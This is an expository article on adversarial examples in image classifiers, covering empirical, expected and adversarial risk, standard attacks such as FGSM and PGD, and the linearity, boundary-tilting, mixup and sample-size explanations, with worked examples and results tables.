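# Do empirical risk minimisation and distribution shift explain adversarial examples?

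## Adversarial examples, empirical risk and distribution shift

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing its true class, and that a machine-learning classifier then gets wrong. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. Given the pixel values of a photograph, for example, it might return "pig" or "airliner". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network fits a collection of labelled examples. In 2013 researchers reported that networks with excellent scores on ordinary photographs misclassify altered copies that people cannot tell from the originals, and the cause is still disputed.

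One explanation of adversarial examples has two parts. Training minimises the average error on a finite sample, which only approximates the error that people care about. An attacker then supplies inputs from a different distribution than the one that produced the sample. Both statements are true, but how much of the brittleness they explain is an open question. Answering it requires definitions, because the usual wording combines several claims that experiments can test separately.

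### What counts as an adversarial example

In the standard illustration, from Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness*, a network labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence. Mądry and Kolter then add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005. The result still looks like the same pig, but the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The attacker computes this noise from the network. Random noise seldom has this effect, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*.

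OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) applies the term to any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, which would include a square of pure static that a network labels "airliner". A narrower meaning is more useful for discussing causes, and Petersen and Zech (2025) define it precisely in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. They compare the trained classifier with a "ground truth", the label that a person would give, which has an extra value for inputs that show nothing relevant. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example to x when it lies within a set distance of x, both belong to the same relevant class under the ground truth, and the classifier classifies x correctly but x′ incorrectly.

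The ground truth in this definition covers inputs that the data do not. No camera would produce a photograph of a panda with computed noise added, yet a person would still call the image a panda. The correct label of an adversarial example can therefore come from human judgement rather than from the data.

The set distance is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. Researchers most often measure it with the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or with ordinary Euclidean distance. A common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in the max norm, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A norm only approximates what people notice. Small rotations can also fool networks, but they change many pixel values by far more than 8.

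Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers report the share that it labels correctly under the strongest attacks they have tried. The true robust accuracy may be lower than this figure but cannot be higher.

Those attacks search for a change that raises the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient of the loss to decide whether to move each pixel up or down, then moves them all by the full budget in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves the image back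 to the nearest point inside it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two attacks of other designs, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. It uses different attacks because some classifiers resist one attack almost completely but are vulnerable to another, and two attacks with the same overall success rate may succeed on different images.

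The benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) ranks defended models by AutoAttack and invites attacks tailored to a particular defence when its score seems too high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many measures, found that AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without robust training below 10% accuracy, so it used weaker attacks to reveal differences between models. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time. This is a fair objection to the benchmark as a model of real attackers, but it still leaves unexplained why ordinary networks make errors so close to images they classify correctly.

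### Expected, empirical and adversarial risk

Let P be the distribution from which pairs of an input x and a label y come, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of classifier f on one pair. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected risk of f is its average loss over the whole distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody knows P for photographs, so nobody can compute this number. What people have is a sample of n pairs, and the average loss over the sample is the empirical risk:

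$$R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical risk from some family of classifiers. Training a neural network on labelled data is at least approximately ERM. The family is the set of networks with a given architecture, and a smooth loss replaces the 0–1 count.

Neither formula has an attacker in it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put one in by letting the worst change within the budget act on each input before the loss applies. The result is the adversarial risk:

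$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The attacker tries to find the maximum, using methods such as FGSM and PGD. Adversarial training tries to minimise the whole expression over a sample by training on attacked images instead of the originals. Under the 0–1 loss, the expected risk is one minus clean accuracy and the adversarial risk is one minus robust accuracy, both taken over the whole distribution. The adversarial risk is always at least as large as the expected risk, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

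There is a good mathematical reason to trust ERM for its own purpose. For a finite family $\mathcal{F}$ and a loss between 0 and 1, Petersen and Zech show that with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the sample, every classifier in the family satisfies

$$|R(f)-R_n(f)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|+\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}$$

With a million candidate classifiers, 50,000 training examples and a 1% allowance for an unlucky sample, the right-hand side is 0.014, so a candidate that makes no errors on the sample makes errors on at most 1.4% of fresh inputs. The bound holds for any P, even one under which some kinds of input are so rare that the sample may contain none, leaving no way to learn about them.

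Petersen and Zech use coffee to explain how a predictor can have low risk and still fail badly on some inputs. Suppose someone rates coffees but never buys any that costs less than a euro. A predictor fitted to these ratings has no data on cheap coffee and may be very wrong about it. Its risk stays low because the same person will do the buying tomorrow and will avoid cheap coffee again. In general, being wrong about a region adds little to the average error when inputs from that region are rare. An attacker is like a new shopper who knows the predictor and therefore chooses the cheapest coffee.

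### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Learning theory has a standard way to divide up the error that ERM leaves. Write f\* for the best possible classifier, f_F for the best one in the chosen family, f_n for the one in the family with the lowest empirical risk, and f̃_n for the one that the training procedure returns when it stops. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess expected risk as follows, averaging over random draws of the sample:

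$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f_F)-R(f^*)]}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f_n)-R(f_F)]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)]}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The equation is exact, because the intermediate terms cancel. Approximation error arises when the family does not contain the best possible classifier. Estimation error comes from minimising risk on a sample instead of on the distribution, and optimisation error comes from stopping the search before it reaches the minimum. A larger family lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, more examples lower the estimation error, and more computing time lowers the optimisation error. For simple linear families with d parameters, Bottou and Bousquet bound the estimation error by a constant times √(d/n), so a hundred times as much data cuts the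 bound to a tenth.

The phrase "the approximation error of ERM" is therefore easy to misread. In the technical sense, it means the error due to the limits of the model family. In a looser sense, it means the error from using a sample in place of the distribution, which is technically called estimation error. The loose sense is natural, since Bottou and Bousquet themselves describe the empirical risk as "already an approximation of the expected risk", and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduce ERM by saying that the training data approximate P. Anyone who blames adversarial examples on approximation error should say which sense they mean, because the technical sense implies that a larger network is needed, while the loose sense implies that more data is needed.

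All three terms are differences between expected risks under P. They can all be zero for a classifier with a high adversarial risk.

### The explanation as three claims

Zhang and colleagues give both parts of the explanation briefly in their proposal to train on blends of pairs of examples. They observe that empirical risk measures a classifier's error at only n points, that a large network can reduce it to zero by memorising those points, and that networks trained by empirical risk minimisation change their predictions drastically on inputs "just outside the training distribution", meaning adversarial examples. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) still makes the first point in much the same way, saying that the sample puts all its weight on isolated points and none on the space between them.

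This wording covers two different places where a classifier might go wrong. One is the space between training points, where fresh natural inputs will land. The other is the space where natural inputs practically never land. More data fill in the former and leave the latter empty. Separating them, and adding the attacker, gives three claims:

- (a) A finite sample leaves errors. The classifier that ERM selects has a higher expected risk than the best in its family, and adversarial examples come from those leftover mistakes.
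- (b) An average loss puts no effective constraint on inputs of negligible probability. This would hold even if someone could minimise the expected risk itself.
- (c) Attackers supply such inputs. The distribution that the classifier meets under attack differs from P, and puts its weight where P has almost none.

If adversarial examples come from leftover sampling errors, they should become rarer as training sets grow, at about the same rate as ordinary test errors. A network with 99% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy is already hard to reconcile with that view, because its few ordinary mistakes would have to lie within a few pixel steps of nearly every image.

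The claim about improbable inputs has wide support. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that standard supervised training does not specify that the chosen function should resist attack. In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues call correct prediction under adversarial changes "completely orthogonal" to the problem that ERM solves, and conclude that the fragility of trained models is unsurprising. Mądry and Kolter describe adversarial noise as a "needle in a haystack" because the harmful directions are so few that a model can still have excellent average performance on natural inputs. The claim is mathematically beyond dispute, but evidence is needed to show whether the errors of real networks occur at inputs that are improbable under P.

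Mądry and Kolter start from the observation that people never use a model on quite the same distribution they trained it on, which is distribution shift in the ordinary sense. A new camera or a different hospital also shifts the distribution, but that shift doesn't depend on the classifier. An attacker chooses inputs after examining the classifier, so each classifier faces its own shifted distribution. If distribution shift explains adversarial examples, they should lie off the data manifold, the thin and roughly low-dimensional part of input space that natural images occupy. Adversarial examples on the manifold would count against this explanation.

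### A fragile classifier with no errors

A case in two dimensions shows that the claim about improbable inputs can hold when sampling error plays no part at all. Let every natural input be a point (x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 0 and with x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is the sign of x₁, and a person would go on labelling by the sign of x₁ if a point were moved off the line. Compare two linear classifiers:

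$$f_1(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x_1),\qquad f_2(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x_1+100\,x_2)$$

The term 100x₂ is zero on the line, so the two functions agree with each other and with the label at every point there. Both therefore have zero empirical risk on every possible sample and zero expected risk. The approximation, estimation and optimisation errors of f₂ are also zero.

Moving the point (1, 0) to (1, −0.011) leaves its true class positive, and f₁ still classifies it correctly. For f₂ the sum becomes 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so f₂ misclassifies it. To change f₁'s answer, an attacker would have to push the point a full unit to the left, across the true boundary, which would also change its true class.

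FGSM exploits this weakness in one step. With a budget of 0.01 in the max norm, it moves (1, 0) to (0.99, −0.01), where the sum for f₂ is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The attacker can shift the sum by up to 0.01 × (1 + 100) = 1.01, which exceeds its largest value on natural inputs. The attacker can therefore make f₂ misclassify every input, so its adversarial risk is 100%. The adversarial risk of f₁ is 1%, from the points within 0.01 of zero. These points count as errors only because the formula keeps their original labels after the attacker has moved them across the true boundary.

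More data do not help, because every further example lies on the line and f₂ classifies it correctly. Even after a billion more, the two classifiers have the same empirical risk. Errors that come from a finite sample, by contrast, shrink as data are added. Suppose, in the same setting, that the family consists of thresholds, sign(x₁ − t), and the sample has 1,000 points. The gap between the rightmost negative example and the leftmost positive one is about 0.004 wide on average, and any t inside the gap gives zero empirical risk. A typical worst choice, t = 0.002, misclassifies one natural input in a thousand. These mistakes all lie next to the true boundary, and with a million examples the gap is a thousand times narrower. This is a simple case of the sampling claim. Finite sampling does produce adversarial examples here, but only for inputs that were already nearly ambiguous, whereas f₂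 fails next to (1, 0), which is as far from the boundary as the data go.

The example is artificial because it gives the region off the line a probability of exactly zero. Suppose instead that one input in a million lands at a random place in the square between −1 and 1, still with the sign of x₁ as its label. The classifier f₂ gets about half of these inputs wrong, so its expected risk rises from zero to about one in two million, and f₁ is now the better classifier by ERM's own standard. But a training set of 50,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing any such input, and no test set of ordinary size would reveal the difference, while the adversarial risk of f₂ remains practically 100%. With tens of millions of examples, ERM would start to rule out f₂. The difference between a region that a sample happens to miss and one that has almost no probability under the distribution is therefore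 a matter of how much data would be needed to cover it.

The construction also works in higher dimensions. Petersen and Zech place the data on a line through the origin and choose a classifier whose weight vector is almost perpendicular to that line, with only a small component α along it. The classifier is right about every natural input, but each of these inputs has an adversarial example at a distance of about α or less. For f₂, α is about 0.01. They also show that a classifier that is right on all natural inputs has no adversarial examples if every other input is meaningless to a person, because there is then no meaningful input left for it to get wrong. Photographs do not meet this condition, since the panda with computed noise added still means something to a person but lies outside the data.

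The coordinate x₂ in this example is always zero on natural data, so it cannot help predict the label. In a rival account, networks instead rely on patterns that do predict the label on natural data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The example also shows only that ERM permits f₂, and doesn't explain why training would arrive at f₂ when f₁ fits the data equally well.

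## The first explanations, 2013 to 2016: rare inputs and linear models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that few people had questioned: that a network which does well on new images also gives the right answer very close to each image. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that makes the network label x + r as l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised

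$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\;l)$$

with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and adjusted the constant c to keep the change small while still producing the label l.

They attacked linear classifiers and small networks trained on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They also attacked AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas 51% of the digits were still classified correctly under random noise so strong that people could hardly read them.

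### Transfer between training samples

Many of the altered digits also fooled networks that had played no part in making them. To find out whether this depended on a shared training set, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. Each network got about 2% of ordinary test images wrong. On altered test images their error rates were:

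| Change to the test images | Average size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest change that fools C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Change for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Adversarial examples can't come only from the particular digits that happened to be in one training sample. If they did, C, which was trained on the other half of the digits, would do no worse on images altered to fool A than on images with equally strong random noise. With the enlarged changes, C misclassifies 43% of the images, against 2.7% for noise. With the smallest changes, C does almost no worse than on noise, but such a change takes the image only just across A's decision boundary, and C will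 classify it correctly if its own boundary lies slightly further out.

The sample has some influence, since changes made for A fool B far more often than they fool C, even though C has the same layer sizes as A. Both halves contain 30,000 images from the same distribution. If samples of that size regularly miss the same rare kinds of input, networks trained on different samples could fail on the same inputs. Transfer is therefore evidence against chance features of one sample being the only cause, but not against a general shortage of data.

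Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found stronger transfer with larger perturbations. They divided MNIST into five disjoint sets of 10,000 images and trained several kinds of model on each set. With an FGSM budget of 0.3, almost a third of the pixel range, logistic regression models, which are linear, misclassified more than 94% of the images made for one another, and deep networks misclassified at least 49%. Later explanations attribute transfer to patterns that different models all learn, but transfer also has a simple geometric reason. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues measured the decision boundaries of pairs of models and found that, in a given direction, the two boundaries are on average closer to each other than to the input.

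### Pockets of improbable inputs

Szegedy and colleagues wondered how a network that generalises well could misclassify inputs so close to every image. They suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, but are dense, like the rational numbers, so some lie near virtually every test image.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier. It labels real numbers as positive or negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, so the classifier's expected risk is zero. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so the adversarial risk is 100% for any budget above zero.

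This is already a form of the distribution-shift account, since the errors lie where the natural distribution puts practically no probability.

The analogy can't be literally true of a neural network, because the network's output changes continuously with its input. If the network scores a wrong class strictly higher at one point, it also does so throughout some small ball around that point. The pockets therefore have some volume, which later researchers measured. Szegedy and colleagues computed limits on how quickly AlexNet's output can change. Each of its eight layers can multiply the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, which ranges from 2.75 to 11 depending on the layer, and the eight factors multiply to about 790,000. A limit that high allows great instability but doesn't prove that any occurs.

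Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to adversarial images and checked whether the wrong label persisted. Eliminating the wrong label completely took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had produced the image, although the labels of correctly classified originals were even more stable under noise. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, explored the space around images more systematically, using 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Around each image, they searched for 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary is close. For a network without adversarial training, a change of Euclidean length 0.5 was enough to reach the boundary in each of the first ten directions. That is less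 than a third of the length of a change that moves every pixel value by 8/255. The boundary mostly stayed close between these directions too, though they could report distances only where it lay within the legal pixel range.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random static and changed it until a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural images of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Adversarial inputs are not confined to tiny pockets. They may well still be improbable, because natural images occupy so little of the space that large regions can have almost no probability.

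### Too linear rather than too flexible

Goodfellow and Szegedy, both members of the 2013 team, and Jonathon Shlens soon argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Early speculation had instead blamed overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and chooses the class by its sign. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no coordinate of η may exceed ε, the attacker does best by using the full ε everywhere and matching the sign of each weight:

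$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\eta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

For an image with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, a perturbation whose signs match those of the weights changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. The aligned change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random change grows only with its square root, so a classifier can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

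Deep networks are not linear, but people build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Over short distances, such a network may behave much like a linear function whose weights are the network's gradient. FGSM finds the worst perturbation for that linear function in one step, and Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence for their view. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, in which each unit returns the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget is about eight times 8/255, and the changes are easy to see, although people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout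 network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images with a budget of 0.1.

Other results are consistent with this explanation. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error under attack at 86% or more, as expected if random noise barely changes the score. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. A committee of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the attacked digits, so averaging across models does not remove the errors. By contrast, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points, misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

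Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. They proposed that networks trained on different samples all resemble roughly the same linear classifier, because training on each sample produces similar weights. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an image altered to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and an RBF network. These results support the proposal for many of the errors, though Goodfellow and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of them.

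The linear explanation adds to the distribution-shift account rather than replacing it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare trained classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data but fails at improbable points. On this explanation, the network fails there because it extrapolates linearly from the region where the data constrained it, even where that leads to absurd answers.

Theorems about untrained networks support the idea that this sensitivity does not require overfitting, since their proofs involve no training data. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with random weights whose layers narrow from input to output. They proved that in most such networks, most inputs x have an adversarial perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For 3,072 pixel values of typical size 0.5,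 this length is about 0.5, ignoring constants, or less than 0.01 per pixel value if spread evenly. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example in many two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to deeper ones. However, untrained networks have not learned to classify accurately, so these theorems cannot explain why training fails to remove the sensitivity.

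### Is high dimension enough?

Tanay and Griffin objected that the linear argument ignores how the score w·x itself grows with the number of inputs. If the score and the attacker's change to it grow in proportion, the attacker gains nothing from the extra inputs. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gives 51 times as many inputs, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations that fooled them were equally visible.

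They also constructed a problem on which a linear SVM has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and then a person couldn't tell which class the image belongs to either.

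These cases show that high dimension and linearity are not sufficient. But enlarging a picture mostly repeats the information already in its pixels, so it doesn't test what happens when a classifier combines many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose that each of 3,072 inputs leans towards the correct class by 0.02 on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. With weights of 0.01, the score averages 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the classifier misclassifies about five natural inputs in a million. An attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the score by 0.96 and raises the error rate above 99%. If each input leaned by 0.1 instead, the average score would be 3.1 and the same attack would almost never succeed. The attack's success therefore depends on whether the evidence in each input is weaker than the budget, and high dimension is dangerous because it lets a classifier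 be accurate using evidence that weak.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, a decision boundary has to cross the data manifold somewhere between the classes, but it also extends beyond the manifold, where it can lie close to the data without misclassifying any of them. They measure the tilt of a linear classifier's boundary by the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer to the input.

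Tilting a boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary changes very few of the classifier's labels. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another, and the boundary tilts along the low-variance direction from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the data change label, but the distance from an average image to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was. The fragile classifier f₂ in the earlier two-dimensional example is the extreme case, where the variance along the tilt direction is zero.

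To see why training would produce such a tilt, Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages close fitting of the training data. With strong regularisation the tilt was about 5% of a right angle, and with weak regularisation it reached 92%. At the weak end, the SVMs overfitted, with training error approaching zero while test error rose. The perturbations also became faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from overfitting, through a nonlinear version of tilting.

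That makes estimation error part of the explanation again, along with the neglect of improbable inputs. The SVM boundaries tilted along directions where the data varied slightly, which let the SVM fit its last few difficult examples. They never tilted along directions with no variance, because tilting there cannot correct any training error.

It is easier to accept that boundaries tilt than that overfitting causes the tilt. If boundaries tilted to fit noise, models trained on different samples should tilt in different ways, which would make it hard to explain why adversarial examples transfer so well between them. One of Tanay and Griffin's experiments is also evidence against overfitting as the cause. They rescaled the digit images so that every direction had the same variance, a common preparation called whitening, and chose the regularisation that gave the best performance. The resulting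 SVM misclassified 1.5% of test images, slightly fewer than without whitening. Yet its boundary was tilted by almost 90 degrees, and changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it. Whitening had magnified directions in which the original images barely varied, and the SVM relied on them heavily. The way data is prepared can therefore tilt a classifier's boundary severely without reducing its clean accuracy.

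*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. The gradient would then point along the data manifold rather than away from it, which would explain why adversarial examples lie closer to the manifold when the network has been adversarially trained.

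## Blaming empirical risk minimisation, 2017 to 2019: memorisation and too little data

Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting, which better regularisation might fix. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues blamed the training principle itself, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Their *mixup* paper presents an argument against ERM and a more informative test of a replacement.

### The memorisation argument

The classical guarantee for ERM assumes that the family of classifiers does not grow with the sample. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in practice. Networks of the time had about a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a hundred million for the roughly one million images of ImageNet, and 20 billion for a text collection of a billion words.

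Earlier experiments had shown that such networks can memorise their training examples even when the labels are random. Zhang and colleagues blame this memorisation for the sharp changes in prediction just outside the training data.

The weak step in the argument is from memorisation to adversarial examples. Networks that can memorise random labels need not do so when the labels are informative, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has evidently done more than memorise. Zhang and colleagues support the claim that memorising causes the sharp changes by citing Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper, which reported the changes but did not trace them to memorisation. Making memorisation harder and checking whether the adversarial examples disappear gives better evidence.

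### Vicinal risk and mixup

Seen as a distribution, a training sample consists of n isolated spikes, each with probability 1/n. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*, explain that such spikes cannot approximate P accurately if P is continuous. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had proposed replacing each spike with a small cloud around the training point, its "vicinity". Vicinal risk minimisation means choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss over these clouds:

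$$R_\nu(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\sim\nu(\cdot\,|\,x_i,y_i)}\big[\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y)\big]$$

If the clouds are Gaussian and their points keep the label of the centre, this amounts to training on noisy copies of the images. Practitioners often add mirrored, slightly rotated and rescaled copies to a training set. These also form vicinities, but someone has to know which changes do not change the class.

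The mixup method needs no such knowledge. It takes two training examples at random and blends both the images and the labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a cat image and a dog image blend into one image, for which the network should answer "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. A parameter α controls the distribution of λ. As α approaches zero, λ is almost always close to 0 or 1, and mixup becomes ERM.

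Zhang and colleagues wanted the network's output to change in a straight line from one example to the next, which is the most gradual way to get from one label to the other. This differs from the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, where their concern was that an attacker could add together many small slopes.

Mixup improved clean accuracy, cutting one residual network's test error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. It also made random labels harder to memorise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, a network trained with ERM fitted more than 99% of the corrupted labels and ended with a test error of 44.6%. A network trained with strong mixup fitted about 14% of them and ended with a test error of 12.7%.

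### Mixup under attack

To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues trained three copies of ResNet-101, a 101-layer residual network, on ImageNet, two with ERM and one with mixup. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a 0 to 255 scale, either in one FGSM step or in ten smaller ones. In the white-box attack, the attacker computed the change from the network under attack. In the black-box attack, the attacker computed it from one ERM network and used it against the other ERM network and the mixup network. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among its five best guesses.

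| Attack | Error measure | ERM | mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | top-1 | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White-box, ten steps | top-1 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| White-box, one step | top-5 | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| White-box, ten steps | top-5 | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Black-box, one step | top-1 | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Black-box, ten steps | top-1 | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Against the one-step attack, the mixup network classifies 24.8% of the images correctly and the ERM network 9.3%. Against the ten-step attack, both misclassify nearly every image, and the mixup network has slightly higher top-5 error. With mixup, nearly every image still has an adversarial example within the same distance, but a single step finds one less often. Mixup's gains against black-box attacks probably arise because a change computed on one ERM network works better on a second ERM network than on a network trained differently.

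Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) got a similar result in *Manifold Mixup* with a variant that blends a network's internal activations at a randomly chosen layer. Against FGSM, a one-step attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.3% with no mixing, 71.5% with mixup and 77.5% with their variant, well above the 56.1% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. However, the variant brought no significant improvement against multi-step attacks such as PGD, so ranking defences by their accuracy against a one-step attack can put them in the wrong order.

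Verma and colleagues did not expect full robustness. Mixing pushes the decision boundary away from the data only in directions towards other examples, but an attacker can use any direction.

So adding points between training examples does not remove adversarial examples. If gaps between the training photographs were the main cause, mixup should have helped against strong attacks as well as weak ones, although a blend of two photographs is a poor substitute for a new one. The result does not rule out the broader complaint against ERM, that it leaves the network's behaviour unspecified away from the data, because mixupVleaves most of that space empty. CIFAR-10 has about 1.25 billion pairs of training images, but mixup adds only the line segment between each pair, and line segments have no volume in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

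A vicinity could instead be every image within the perturbation budget. The vicinal risk would still average the loss over those images, whereas the adversarial risk is the highest loss among them. A few harmful directions among thousands barely change an average, which is why training on random noise did so little for Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network. The failure of mixup is therefore no evidence against adversarial training, which also replaces ERM.

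### Robustness may need a larger sample

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) started from a puzzling result of adversarial training. A large network trained this way on CIFAR-10 learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%, then the best published figure. It had overfitted badly, but almost only in its robustness. On MNIST, the same method gave a robust accuracy of about 90%, with a small gap between training and test images.

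To find out whether such a gap can be unavoidable, Schmidt and colleagues studied a model simple enough for proofs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d coordinates:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$$

The two classes are thus round Gaussian clouds centred on θ and −θ, and c is a small constant. A learner that has seen one example can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this classifier mislabels at most 1% of new inputs.

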